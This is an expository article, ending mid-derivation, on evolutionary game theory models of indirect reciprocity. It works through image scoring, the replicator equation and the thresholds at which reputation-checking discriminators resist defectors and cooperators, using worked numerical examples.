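# Evolutionary dynamics of cooperators, defectors and players who check reputations

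## What are the three types, and how does the replicator equation track them?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation in which the return for a good deed comes from a third party rather than the person who was helped. It depends on reputation, because people who see or hear of a good deed may later treat the doer well. In direct reciprocity, the same two people meet repeatedly and return each other's help. Evolutionary game theorists study how kinds of behaviour spread or die out according to how well the players using them do. They have a simple model of indirect reciprocity with three types of player: one always helps, one never helps, and one helps only people with a good reputation. Which types survive depends on the initial mix, and the replicator equation is the standard tool for tracking how that mix changes over time.

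### The donation game and image scoring

Each encounter in the model is a donation game between two players who are paired at random and randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a cost c, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. If b = 3 and c = 1, a donor who thinks only of this encounter refuses and saves 1. But a player who is donor once and recipient once gains 2 if everybody helps and nothing if everybody refuses. The two players will almost certainly never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favor.

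The idea that a third party might return a favour is older than the model. The biologist Robert Trivers mentioned it in 1971, though he was mainly interested in favours between the same two individuals, and called it "generalised altruism". In the economist Robert Sugden's 1986 version, a randomly chosen member of a group needs help, the others may contribute, and anyone who doesn't help a member in good standing loses their own good standing. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term indirect reciprocity and argued in a 1987 book that moral systems rest on it. In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled favours that travel round a closed loop of people until they reach the first giver, and found that cooperation needs small, long-lasting loops. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, attributed this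 result to the loop model's lack of reputations and built a model based on reputation.

Nowak and Sigmund's rule for reputations is image scoring. Every player starts with a score of 0, which goes up by one each time he helps as a donor and down by one each time he refuses, whoever the recipient was. A player's strategy is a threshold, k, and he helps anyone whose score is at least k. In the computer simulations scores ran from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helped everybody and a player with k = 6 helped nobody. For the mathematical analysis they reduced the scale to two labels. A player is good if he helped on his last turn as donor and bad if he refused.

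Nowak and Sigmund also reduced the thresholds to three types. A cooperator always helps, a defector never does, and a discriminator helps good recipients and refuses bad ones. Discriminators also help recipients they know nothing about, as in the first round. This assumption rests on Nowak and Sigmund's analysis of discriminators who vary in how readily they trust strangers, which showed that the more trusting ones outcompete the less trusting wherever discriminators can survive at all. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad himself, because the refusal alone determines his label. He would stay good under other assessment rules, such as Sugden's.

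### Fitness

A player lives through several rounds. In the simplest version of the model, each player is donor once and recipient once in every round, with a different random partner each time. The number of rounds may be fixed, or another round may follow each one with probability w, which gives 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The fitness of a type is its expected total payoff over all rounds.

How well each type does depends on who else is in the population. Let x, y and z be the shares of cooperators, defectors and discriminators, so that x + y + z = 1. The first of the two 1998 papers instead uses x for discriminators and z for cooperators, and the second uses x1, x2 and x3 for cooperators, defectors and discriminators. Suppose that half the players are cooperators, 30% are defectors and 20% are discriminators, that everyone knows everyone else's label, that nobody makes mistakes, and that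 each player lives for two rounds. Again b = 3 and c = 1.

| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 | 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Defector | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Discriminator | 2.1 − 1 = 1.1 | 2.1 − 0.7 = 1.4 | 2.5 |

In round 1 nobody has a reputation, so cooperators and discriminators, who make up 70% of the population, help whomever they meet. Every player therefore expects to receive 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. In round 2 the defectors have bad reputations and only the cooperators still help them, so they expect to receive just 1.5. The discriminators refuse to help the 30% of recipients who are defectors, so they give up 0.7 on average instead of 1. With these shares, defectors still have the highest total payoff after two rounds.

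### The replicator equation

Let Px, Py and Pz be the fitness of the three types and P̄ the average over the whole population, P̄ = xPx + yPy + zPz. The replicator equation is then

dx/dt = x(Px − P̄)

dy/dt = y(Py − P̄)

dz/dt = z(Pz − P̄)

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes with time. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the average and shrinks if it is below, and the growth relative to the type's present size is exactly the gap between the two. In the example the average is 2.68. Cooperators change at the rate 0.5 × (2.2 − 2.68) = −0.24, defectors at +0.276 and discriminators at −0.036. The three rates add up to zero, as they must if the shares are to go on adding up to 1.

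Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation to the study of games in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978), and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave it its present name in 1983. Taylor and Jonker assumed that each player leaves offspring of his own type at a rate equal to his fitness. The number of cooperators then grows at the relative rate Px, and the whole population grows at the relative rate P̄. The share x is the number of cooperators divided by the size of the population. Since the relative growth rate of a fraction is that of its numerator minus that of its denominator, x grows at the relative rate Px − P̄. Multiplying this rate by x gives the first line of the equation.

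The replicator equation can also be derived from imitation, which suits humans because people mostly pick up habits from each other rather than from their parents' genes. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) uses this derivation for the three types. From time to time, a player compares his payoff with that of another player, drawn at random. If the other has done better, he switches to the other's type with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Otherwise he keeps his own type.

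Consider the traffic between cooperators and defectors. A defector looks at a cooperator, or a cooperator at a defector, with a frequency proportional to xy in either case. If cooperators earn more, only defectors switch, and cooperators gain a·xy(Px − Py), where a is the constant of proportionality. If defectors earn more, only cooperators switch, and the very same expression, now negative, is the cooperators' loss. The traffic between cooperators and discriminators is a·xz(Px − Pz) by the same reasoning. Together these give

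dx/dt = a·x[y(Px − Py) + z(Px − Pz)].

Adding x(Px − Px), which is zero, lets us write the bracket as (x + y + z)Px − (xPx + yPy + zPz). This equals Px − P̄ because x + y + z = 1. The constant a only sets the speed of the dynamics. In the example, the bracket is 0.3 × (−1.4) + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.48, which matches the earlier value of Px − P̄.

The economist Karl Schlag gave an argument for the proportional rule that does not depend on its mathematical convenience. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) considered people who choose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, remember only the present round and can observe one other person. He looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the options turn out to be worth. Any such rule that ever changes a person's action does so by imitation, and the best is to copy a better performer with a probability proportional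 to how much better he did. In a large population where everyone follows this rule, behaviour approximates the replicator dynamic. Always copying whoever did better, by contrast, can lower expected payoffs. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that under that rule a type grows when its payoff exceeds the median payoff instead of the mean. The replicator equation therefore rests on a particular account of how people learn, though Brandt and Sigmund add that many other dynamics behave similarly.

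### Setting the defectors' payoff to zero

The rates of change depend only on differences in fitness between the types. Adding the same amount K to Px, Py and Pz raises the average by K(x + y + z), which equals K because x + y + z = 1. The gap between each type's fitness and the average therefore stays the same, and so do the rates of change. K may depend on the mix of types, as long as it is the same for all three at any given moment.

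We can therefore subtract the defectors' fitness from everyone's, as Nowak and Sigmund do, and Brandt and Sigmund as well. Defectors then have Py = 0, and Px and Pz measure how much better or worse the other two types do than defectors. In the example, the payoffs 2.2, 3.6 and 2.5 become −1.4, 0 and −1.1, the average becomes −0.92, and the cooperators' share still changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−1.4 + 0.92) = −0.24. The defectors' equation simplifies to dy/dt = −yP̄, so their share falls exactly when the new average is positive.

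Adjusting the payoffs greatly simplifies the algebra, but the adjusted payoffs no longer measure how well off players are. Each player may earn 0 per round in a population of defectors and b − c in a population of cooperators, and the adjusted payoffs do not show this difference.

### A case with numbers: cooperators against defectors

Leave out the discriminators, so that z = 0 and y = 1 − x. In each round a player of either type meets a donor who is a cooperator with probability x, and so expects bx as a recipient. The cooperator also pays c. Subtract the defectors' bx from both, and Px = −c, Py = 0 and P̄ = −cx. The equation for cooperators is

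dx/dt = x(−c + cx) = −c·x(1 − x).

The benefit b drops out of the equation because help goes to cooperators and defectors alike, so it gives cooperators no advantage. The right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators die out from any starting mix of the two types.

The ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), shrinks at the constant relative rate c, so we can calculate how long cooperators last. If c = 1 and the population starts with 90% cooperators, a ratio of 9 to 1, cooperators' share falls to one half after 2.2 units of time, to 10% after 4.4 and to 1% after 6.8. More rounds per lifetime only speed this up. Although each player who switches to defection earns more than he would have by staying a cooperator, the average payoff per round before the subtraction, (b − c)x, falls towards 0, from 1.8 if b = 3.

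### Reading the triangle

The three types' shares add up to one, so any two determine the third, and a triangle with a corner for each type can show all three. A corner represents a population of that type alone, a point on an edge represents a mixture of the two types at its ends, and a point inside represents a mixture of all three. Each type's share rises from zero on the edge opposite its corner to one at the corner. At the centre, each type makes up one third of the population. The point halfway between the discriminators' corner and the middle of the opposite edge represents half discriminators, a quarter cooperators and a quarter defectors. If the discriminators' corner is at the top, all points at the same height have the same share of discriminators, z.

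The replicator equation gives the direction and speed at which the population's mix changes at every point. Curves with arrows show the paths that populations follow from different starting mixes. The case just worked out is the edge between cooperators and defectors, where the arrow runs all the way to the defectors' corner.

A path that starts on an edge, where one type is missing, stays on it. The missing type has no members to reproduce or be copied, so it can return only through something outside the equation, such as a mutation or a newcomer of that type. To find out whether defectors can invade a population of helpers, theorists start with a population on the defector-free edge, add a few defectors and follow the path from there.

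### Rest points and stability

A rest point is a mix that the replicator equation leaves unchanged. This happens when all the types present earn the same payoff. The three corners are always rest points, because only one type is present at each and its payoff is the population average.

A rest point is stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if all such paths also lead back to it. On the edge between cooperators and defectors, the defectors' corner is asymptotically stable and the cooperators' corner is unstable, because a single defector is enough to move the population away from all-cooperation. The edge between cooperators and discriminators shows how the two definitions differ. Without defectors or mistakes, everybody has a good reputation, both types help everybody, and they earn the same at every mix, so every point on this edge is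 a rest point. A population pushed along the edge neither returns nor moves further away. Only chance then shifts the shares, which biologists call neutral drift.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody could do better by behaving differently. In a population, it is a rest point where no absent type would earn more than the types present. A lone defector among cooperators earns b per round while they earn b − c, so the cooperators' corner is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −c while they earn 0, so the defectors' corner is a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, but neither converse is true.

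Evolutionary stability is the oldest of these notions in biology; John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, a small group of any other type dies out. Brandt and Sigmund's definition has two conditions. First, no other type does better against the resident type than the resident does against itself. Second, if another type does equally well against the resident, the resident does better against that type than that type does against itself. Defectors are stable against cooperators by the first condition alone, because against a defector, another defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −c. Discriminators are not stable against cooperators because they fail the second condition. The two types earn the same as each other, whether they meet a discriminator or a cooperator.

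Maynard Smith mistakenly accepted the claim that Tit For Tat, the strategy of helping a partner at first and then copying whatever that partner did last, is evolutionarily stable. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that it is not, because unconditional cooperators do just as well among Tit For Tat players. Brandt and Sigmund argue that this matters because cooperators who can spread unopposed may allow defectors to invade. When Nowak and Sigmund write that discriminators can be evolutionarily stable, they mean stable against defectors only.

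Evolutionary stability and stability under the replicator equation nearly coincide, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* describes the fit as imperfect. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, an evolutionarily stable state is also stable under their equation. They also gave a game with three types in which the converse fails. In that game, a small group made up of two types can earn more on average than the residents, so the state is not evolutionarily stable. But one of the two types earns much more than the other, so the group's make-up changes as it grows, and the population returns to its original state.

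The last term, bistable, describes a contest with two possible end states, in which the starting mix decides which one the population reaches. Driving on the left or the right is an example. Let x be the share of drivers who keep left, and let a driver's payoff be the share of others who keep to the same side, which is x for the left and 1 − x for the right. For two types, the replicator equation gives the rate of change of x as x(1 − x) times the difference in payoff, here x(1 − x)(2x − 1). If x starts above one half, the left takes over, and if it starts below one half, the right does. The halfway mix is an unstable rest point that separates the two outcomes. If the payoffs are reversed, so that each type does better the rarer it is, as with animals that choose between two equally rich feeding grounds, every mixed population moves to the halfway mix. Hofbauer and Sigmund list these two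 outcomes and a third for any contest between two types with payoffs of this simple kind. In the third, one type drives out the other from every mixed start, as defectors do to cooperators. The only exception is the trivial case in which both types always earn the same.

### What the equation takes for granted

The replicator equation treats each type's share of the population as changing smoothly. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that, strictly, this requires an infinitely large population or shares averaged over many populations. In a finite population, chance can eliminate a type that earns more than the rest. The equation also assumes a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and cooperators cannot cluster together.

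The replicator equation suits populations in which births, deaths or changes of mind happen continuously. If whole generations replace each other at once, the population moves in jumps. Taylor and Jonker constructed a game with three types in which a state that is stable in continuous time becomes unstable because each jump overshoots. Nowak and Sigmund model players who live in generations, but they use the continuous equation, as a limiting case of the generational one, because it is easier to read.

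## When can reputation checkers hold out against defectors?

Unlike cooperators, discriminators stop helping players who have refused others, so they can beat defectors if they are common enough to begin with. To find how common they must be, we leave cooperators out for now, so that a share z of the population are discriminators and the other 1 − z are defectors. We also assume that nobody makes mistakes, though mistakes would change the results considerably.

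### Round by round

In round 1 the discriminators help whomever they meet, so every player, defectors included, expects to receive bz. Helping lowers a discriminator's payoff by c, so the discriminators finish the round c behind the defectors. Nowak and Sigmund compare this first act of help to an entrance fee for the club of good players.

By round 2 every defector has refused someone and is bad. Defectors never help, so they stay bad and nobody helps them again. The discriminators all helped in round 1, so they are good. A discriminator now receives b if his donor is another discriminator and loses c if his recipient is one. Each happens with probability z, so his expected payoff is (b − c)z.

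In round 2, discriminators who meet a defector refuse to help, and image scoring makes them bad for it. Only a share z of the discriminators, or z² of the whole population, are therefore still good in round 3, when a discriminator expects a payoff of (b − c)z². Other discriminators refuse to help the discriminators who have turned bad, and so turn bad themselves. A bad discriminator can recover by helping a good recipient, but there are fewer good recipients in every round. In round n a discriminator expects (b − c)zⁿ⁻¹ and a defector nothing.

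With b = 4, c = 1, w = 0.75 and equal shares of the two types, the first four rounds go as follows.

| Round | Chance that it takes place | Share of players who are good | Defector's payoff | Discriminator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no labels yet | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |

The discriminators make up for the loss of round 1 mostly in round 2. Later rounds add less and less.

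### The payoff gap

Round n takes place with probability wⁿ⁻¹. Weighting each round's gap by this probability and adding up gives

Pz − Py = −c + (b − c)(wz + w²z² + w³z³ + …).

The series in brackets sums to wz/(1 − wz), and so

Pz − Py = (wbz − c)/(1 − wz).

An act of help costs c and gives the helper a good reputation for the next round. That round takes place with probability w, the helper's donor is then a discriminator with probability z, and the help is worth b. Each act of help therefore has an expected net payoff of wbz − c. A discriminator performs an average of 1 + wz + w²z² + … = 1/(1 − wz) such acts in a lifetime, and the gap is the product of this number and the net payoff per act.

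By the same reasoning, a discriminator who turns a defector away saves c but gives up wbz, so wherever discriminators do better than defectors, each refusal leaves the discriminator worse off than helping would have. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, describe this as a costly form of punishment and report that it made theorists sceptical of the model. It also means that cooperators can gain on discriminators, because cooperators never refuse anyone.

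### The threshold

Discriminators do better than defectors if wbz > c, that is, if z is above c/(wb), and worse if z is below that threshold. So z increases if it starts above the threshold and decreases if it starts below it, which makes the contest bistable.

With b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.75, the threshold for the discriminators' share of the population is 1/3. At a share of 20%, their payoff minus the defectors' is (0.6 − 1)/0.85, or about −0.47, so their share shrinks. At 50%, the difference is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, so their share grows. Discriminators reach 90% after about 1.0 unit of time if they start at 50%, and after 3.3 units if they start at 35%, just above the threshold. If they start at 20%, they fall to 1% after 4.0 units.

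The contest between discriminators and defectors is a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, because each strategy does better once it is common enough. Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, stress that defectors are always evolutionarily stable, however well reputation works. A lone discriminator among defectors loses c by helping in round 1 and never receives help in return. Bistability also occurs outside image scoring. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) finds that a single unstable mix again separates the two outcomes in a model where a donor's new label may depend on the recipient's label.

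Discriminators are stable against defectors only if the threshold is below 1, which requires w > c/b. In the example, c/b is 1/4, so the average number of rounds must exceed 4/3. More rounds lower the threshold, but never below c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out the case in which everyone plays exactly N rounds. The threshold is then the value of z that solves

z + z² + … + zᴺ⁻¹ = c/(b − c).

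For b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3 with two rounds, 0.26 with three and 0.25 with four. If the number of rounds is random, with a probability w = 0.75 of another round, players still get four rounds on average, but the threshold rises to 1/3. One life in four then ends after the first round, when discriminators have helped others and gained nothing in return. The occasional very long life doesn't make up for this, because later rounds add so little.

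Discriminators can't lower the threshold by being less generous to strangers. In Nowak and Sigmund's formula for N rounds, if discriminators help in round 1 only with probability p, the whole payoff gap between them and defectors is multiplied by p. The sign of the gap doesn't change, so the threshold stays the same. All later help depends on somebody having gained a good reputation in round 1, so helping strangers less often reduces the number of helpful acts without changing what each one earns.

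### When players know only some reputations

Even in a small group, few people see everything that happens, so Nowak and Sigmund added a probability q that a donor knows the recipient's label. Discriminators help recipients whose label they don't know, as they do in round 1. Nowak and Sigmund also changed how roles are assigned. Each player is now either donor or recipient in a round, with equal chance, instead of being each once.

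Defectors now do better for two reasons. A defector keeps his good label until he first acts as donor, so half the defectors still have one in round 2, a quarter in round 3, and so on. Even after he loses it, donors who don't know his label go on helping him.

The threshold again follows from what an act of help brings back. The helper's good label lasts until his next turn as donor. The next round takes place and casts him as recipient with probability w/2, the one after does so as well with probability (w/2)², and so on. He can therefore expect w/2 + (w/2)² + … = w/(2 − w) turns as recipient before his label is up for revision. In each, the good label matters only if the donor is a discriminator who knows it, which has probability qz, because discriminators who don't know it would have helped anyway. An act of help therefore brings back bqz·w/(2 − w). Setting this equal to c gives the threshold

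z = c(2 − w)/(bwq).

The gap itself is more complicated. With no cooperators, Nowak and Sigmund's formula reads

Pz − Py = (bqz − c)(1 − q)/[2(1 − w)(1 − qz)] − bq/(2 − w) + q(b − c)(1 − z)/[(1 − qz)(2 − w − wqz)].

For b = 4, c = 1, q = 0.5 and w = 0.9, the threshold share of discriminators is 1.1/1.8, or about 0.61. The gap is −0.68 when half the players are discriminators, zero at the threshold and 1.36 when 80% are.

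Discriminators can resist defectors only if this threshold is below 1. Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the average number of rounds:

1/(1 − w) > (bq + c)/(bq − c), provided that q > c/b.

If q is c/b or less, no number of rounds is enough, because (2 − w)/w is greater than 1 for every w below 1. As q falls towards c/b, the number of rounds needed grows without limit. The table shows this for b = 4 and c = 1.

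| Chance of knowing a recipient's label (q) | Average number of rounds must exceed | Threshold if players average ten rounds (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 11 | none: defectors always win |
| 0.25 | no number is enough | none: defectors always win |

When c is much smaller than b, reputation checkers need few rounds to hold out against defectors. For b = 1, c = 0.1 and complete information, the values in Nowak and Sigmund's main simulations, the formula gives a minimum of about 1.2 rounds. The simulations, which included many more strategies than these two, required about two. A defector with two turns suffers for defecting only if he is first donor and then recipient, which has a probability of 1/4.

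Nowak and Sigmund also simulated groups in which only some players saw each act. On average, ten randomly chosen onlookers and the recipient updated their opinion of the donor, whatever the size of the group. Strategies that help strangers made up 90% of the population over the long run in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100, although players had the same average number of interactions in all three. These simulations included unconditional cooperators, so they don't test the two-type formula directly, but the results are consistent with it, since a smaller share of a larger group knows what any one player did. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A Tale of Two Defectors*, likewise found that indirect reciprocity is very sensitive to the amount of information available.

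### The likeness to Hamilton's rule

The condition q > c/b has the same form as the best-known result on altruism between relatives. In the 1960s the biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative if r > c/b, where r is the relatedness of the two, the probability that a gene in one is also present in the other by descent. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for cousins it is 1/8. Nowak and Sigmund pointed out that their condition replaces relatedness with acquaintance.

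*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a short derivation of the same condition. Two players meet, and each acts once as donor and once as recipient. The entries are the payoffs to the player named on the left.

| | Against a discriminator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

A defector among discriminators saves the cost c but loses the benefit b whenever the other player knows his reputation, which happens with probability q. Discriminators therefore do better than he does, and can hold out against defectors, if bq > c.

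The payoff table assumes that discriminators always help each other. Under image scoring, however, a discriminator who has just refused a defector gets no help from a discriminator who knows about the refusal. This makes no difference when almost everybody is a discriminator, because there is hardly anyone to refuse, so the condition for resisting a few defectors is the same. It matters a great deal in mixed populations. For b = 4, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the payoff table gives a threshold of 1/3, but under image scoring the threshold is above 1/2 however long the game lasts.

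The condition q > c/b least resembles Hamilton's rule when helpers are rare. Nowak describes a population in which individuals have a fraction r of their interactions with relatives of their own type and the rest with random members of the population. Helpers are then ahead of defectors by rb − c at every mix. If r = 0.5, b = 4 and c = 1, they are ahead by 1 whether they make up 1% of the population or 99%. Taylor and Nowak confirm that kin selection in the donation game never produces bistability, so one type always drives out the other. So when Hamilton's rule holds, helpers can spread from a handful. The condition q > c/b means only that discriminators who are already established can hold out, if they also play enough rounds.

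The difference arises because the reputation model's counterpart to relatedness changes as the population evolves, whereas r is fixed in Nowak's calculation. In the reputation model, an act of help brings back b multiplied by wqz/(2 − w), where z is the fraction of discriminators, and this multiplier has to exceed c/b, just as r does. It approaches q only when nearly everyone is a discriminator and the game goes on almost indefinitely, so q > c/b is Hamilton's rule for the most favourable case.

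Some theorists think the connection goes deeper than a similar formula. Fletcher and Zwick (2006), in *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, argue that a generalised version of Hamilton's rule by the biologist David Queller unites reciprocity and kin selection in one theory. Queller's version also covers conditional behaviour and helpers who are not genetically similar to the recipients. Taylor and Nowak accept that the mathematics of kin selection is fairly general but deny that kin selection must therefore drive all evolution of cooperation. Both positions can be right, since a single inequality may describe every case in which helpers receive help, while family ties and reputation remain different reasons why they receive it.

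### Getting over the threshold

If a population starts with too few discriminators, the replicator equation leads to all-defection. Something outside the equation would have to raise their share above the threshold, and Nowak and Sigmund mention chance fluctuations. This is more plausible when the required increase is small. With b = 4, c = 1, q = 0.5 and w = 0.9, chance would have to turn more than 60% of a population of defectors into discriminators while selection favors defectors. With b = 10, c = 1, complete information and the same w, 13% would be enough. Fluctuations of that size are much more likely in a small population than in a large one.

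Discriminators who meet each other more often than chance would have it need no such luck. Take Nowak's assumption about relatives and apply it to a few discriminators in a population of defectors, with complete information and with every player donor once and recipient once per round. A discriminator has a fraction r of his interactions with other discriminators, and everyone else he meets is a defector. In round 1 he expects br − c, and in round n after that (b − c)rⁿ⁻¹. The defectors, who hardly ever meet a discriminator, earn practically nothing. Over a lifetime the discriminator is ahead if

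br − c + (b − c)wr/(1 − wr) > 0.

For b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.75, this holds once r exceeds about 0.15, whereas unconditional helpers would need 0.25. A little clustering, as among families or neighbours, could therefore let discriminators start to spread where neither reputation nor kinship would be enough alone.

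## What happens when unconditional cooperators join the contest?

Once discriminators are above the threshold, they can keep out defectors but not cooperators. Cooperators help everybody, so they always have good labels and discriminators never refuse them. Nowak and Sigmund worked out the consequences in the second of their 1998 papers, starting with players who live for exactly two rounds. Each player is again donor once and recipient once per round, everybody knows everybody's label, and nobody makes mistakes.

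### Payoffs over two rounds

With symbols in place of numbers, the earlier example of fitness over two rounds becomes

cooperators: 2b(x + z) − 2c

defectors: 2bx + bz

discriminators: 2b(x + z) − 2c + cy.

Subtracting the defectors' total from all three gives

Px = bz − 2c, Py = 0, Pz = bz − 2c + cy.

The term bz is the payoff from having a good label in round 2, and 2c is the payoff given up by helping twice. Discriminators do better than cooperators by cy, the amount they save by refusing to help defectors in the last round. Refusing gives them a bad label, but this doesn't lower their payoff because there is no third round.

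### The equation for the discriminators' share

The average payoff is P̄ = xPx + zPz = (x + z)(bz − 2c) + cyz. Since x + z = 1 − y, subtracting it from Pz leaves

Pz − P̄ = y[(b − c)z − c],

and the replicator equation becomes

dz/dt = yz[(b − c)z − c].

The cooperators' share x no longer appears. The bracket is the two-round payoff gap between discriminators and defectors in the contest without cooperators. Discriminators therefore increase when their share exceeds c/(b − c), the same threshold as before, however many cooperators there are. For b = 4 and c = 1, this threshold is 1/3. Because of the factor y, the discriminators' share changes only while defectors are present.

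Take a population of 40% cooperators, 20% defectors and 40% discriminators, again with b = 4 and c = 1.

| Type | Share | Payoff | Payoff minus average (−0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.16 |
| Defector | 0.2 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Discriminator | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.04 |

At this point, discriminators earn less than defectors but still spread, because the cooperators' low payoffs bring the population average below what discriminators earn. Defectors and discriminators both grow at the cooperators' expense.

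### The whole triangle

In the triangle, discriminators are at the top corner, cooperators at the bottom left and defectors at the bottom right, so height shows the discriminators' share, z. Two rules determine where every path goes. First, as just derived, discriminators increase when z is above 1/3 and decrease when it is below. Second, the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes at the relative rate Px − Py = bz − 2c, so it rises when z is above 2c/b, here 1/2, and falls when z is below it.

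Along the bottom edge, where there are no discriminators, the population moves to the defectors' corner. The right-hand edge shows the bistable contest between defectors and discriminators, with its unstable rest point at a height of 1/3. The left-hand edge, where there are no defectors, consists entirely of rest points. There are no rest points inside the triangle, because discriminators earn cy more than cooperators whenever defectors are present, so the three payoffs are never equal.

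When b is 4c, a horizontal path crosses the triangle at a height of c/(b − c) = 1/3 and passes through the centre, where all three types have equal shares. Along this path the discriminators' share stays fixed while defectors replace cooperators, until the population reaches the right-hand edge with one third discriminators and two thirds defectors. (The 1998 report once prints the height of the path's left end as b/(b − c), which must be a misprint for c/(b − c) because b/(b − c) is more than 1.)

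The path separates two regions. Below it, discriminators decline and defectors gain on cooperators, so every population that includes defectors ends at the all-defector corner. This happens even to a population with 1% defectors, 69% cooperators and 30% discriminators. Above the path, discriminators increase as long as any defectors remain, and every population ends on the left-hand edge, where there are no defectors. The population in the worked example is in this upper region. Its defectors rise from 20% to 26%, then fall to zero, leaving 77% discriminators and 23% cooperators.

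If b is less than 2c, the horizontal path would lie above the top corner, and defectors win from every mixed starting population. Two rounds are then too few for a player to gain more from a good label than it gives up to earn it.

### Drift, and invasions that fail

If the defectors have gone, only neutral drift changes the mix of cooperators and discriminators. The mix moves up and down the left-hand edge as some players happen to have more offspring or imitators than others.

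Occasionally a few defectors appear, through mutation or because someone tries a new behavior. A lone defector among helpers receives b in round 1 and b(1 − z) in round 2, which totals 8 − 4z with b = 4. The helpers earn 2(b − c) = 6 each. The defector earns more than they do if z is below 1/2, so the newcomers' success depends on how far the mixture has drifted when they arrive.

If discriminators make up more than half the population, defectors earn less than everyone else from the start and disappear. If discriminators make up less than a third, defectors take over. Between one third and one half, defectors do well at first because there are many cooperators to exploit. But as cooperators become rarer, discriminators become more common, and once they pass one half, defectors decline. In *The Social Life of Automata*, Sigmund (1998) calls this a Pyrrhic victory, because the defectors deplete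 the supply of cooperators they exploit.

We can calculate how each failed invasion ends. Nowak and Sigmund credit the mathematician Josef Hofbauer with finding a quantity that stays constant along every path,

x[(b − c)z − c]/z².

On the left-hand edge x is 1 − z, and the quantity equals b/z − c/z² − (b − c). It has the same value at two heights, z₀ where a path leaves the edge and z₁ where it returns, if

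1/z₀ + 1/z₁ = b/c.

With b = 4 and c = 1, a mixture that starts with 40% discriminators therefore ends up with 1/(4 − 2.5), or 67%, discriminators. The table assumes that only a few defectors arrive.

| Discriminators when defectors arrive | Defectors at their peak | Discriminators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 40% | 13% | 67% |
| 35% | 40% | 88% |
| 34% | 51% | 94% |

The closer defectors come to taking over, the fewer cooperators they leave for later defectors to exploit, which makes the next invasion harder. At 34%, defectors briefly make up half the population, and hardly any cooperators remain afterwards.

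Defectors therefore do best if they invade rarely. They can take over only after the share of discriminators has drifted from above 1/2 to below 1/3, which takes time. If a few defectors arrive during this drift, they are wiped out and the share jumps back above 1/2. Frequent invasions thus keep enough discriminators in the society to repel defectors, but the society may lose its discriminators by chance if no defectors arrive for a long time.

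The size of this effect depends on the width of the zone that drift must cross, c(b − 2c)/[b(b − c)]. For b = 4c the width is 1/6 of the population, which is close to its maximum. The zone is narrower when b is only slightly more than 2c and when b is much larger than 4c.

More rounds narrow it too. With N rounds, the discriminators' equation becomes

dz/dt = yz[(b − c)(z + z² + … + zᴺ⁻¹) − c],

and the bracket is again the payoff gap from the contest without cooperators. Cooperators now gain on defectors if z is above Nc/[(N − 1)b]. For b = 4 and c = 1 the boundaries are as follows.

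| Rounds | Defectors take over if z is below | Defectors decline at once if z is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Both boundaries approach c/b as lives get longer, and the zone of failed invasions closes.

### Discriminators who distrust strangers

Now return to discriminators who help a stranger only with probability p, which Nowak and Sigmund call the discriminator's prejudice. For two rounds the payoffs relative to defectors are then

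Px = bz − 2c, Pz = −cp − cx + (b − c)pz.

The cooperators' payoff is the same as before. A discriminator now gives up cp in round 1 and has a good label in round 2 only with probability p.

This breaks the tie between discriminators and cooperators. Even without defectors, some discriminators refuse a stranger in round 1, get a bad reputation, and are then refused by other discriminators in round 2. With x = 1 − z, the difference Pz − Px is (1 − p)[c − (b − c)z]. Discriminators therefore do better than cooperators when their share z is below c/(b − c) and worse when it is above, so every mixture on the left-hand edge moves to a height of 1/3 instead of drifting neutrally.

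Inside the triangle the discriminators' equation is

dz/dt = z[p(1 − z) − x][(b − c)z − c].

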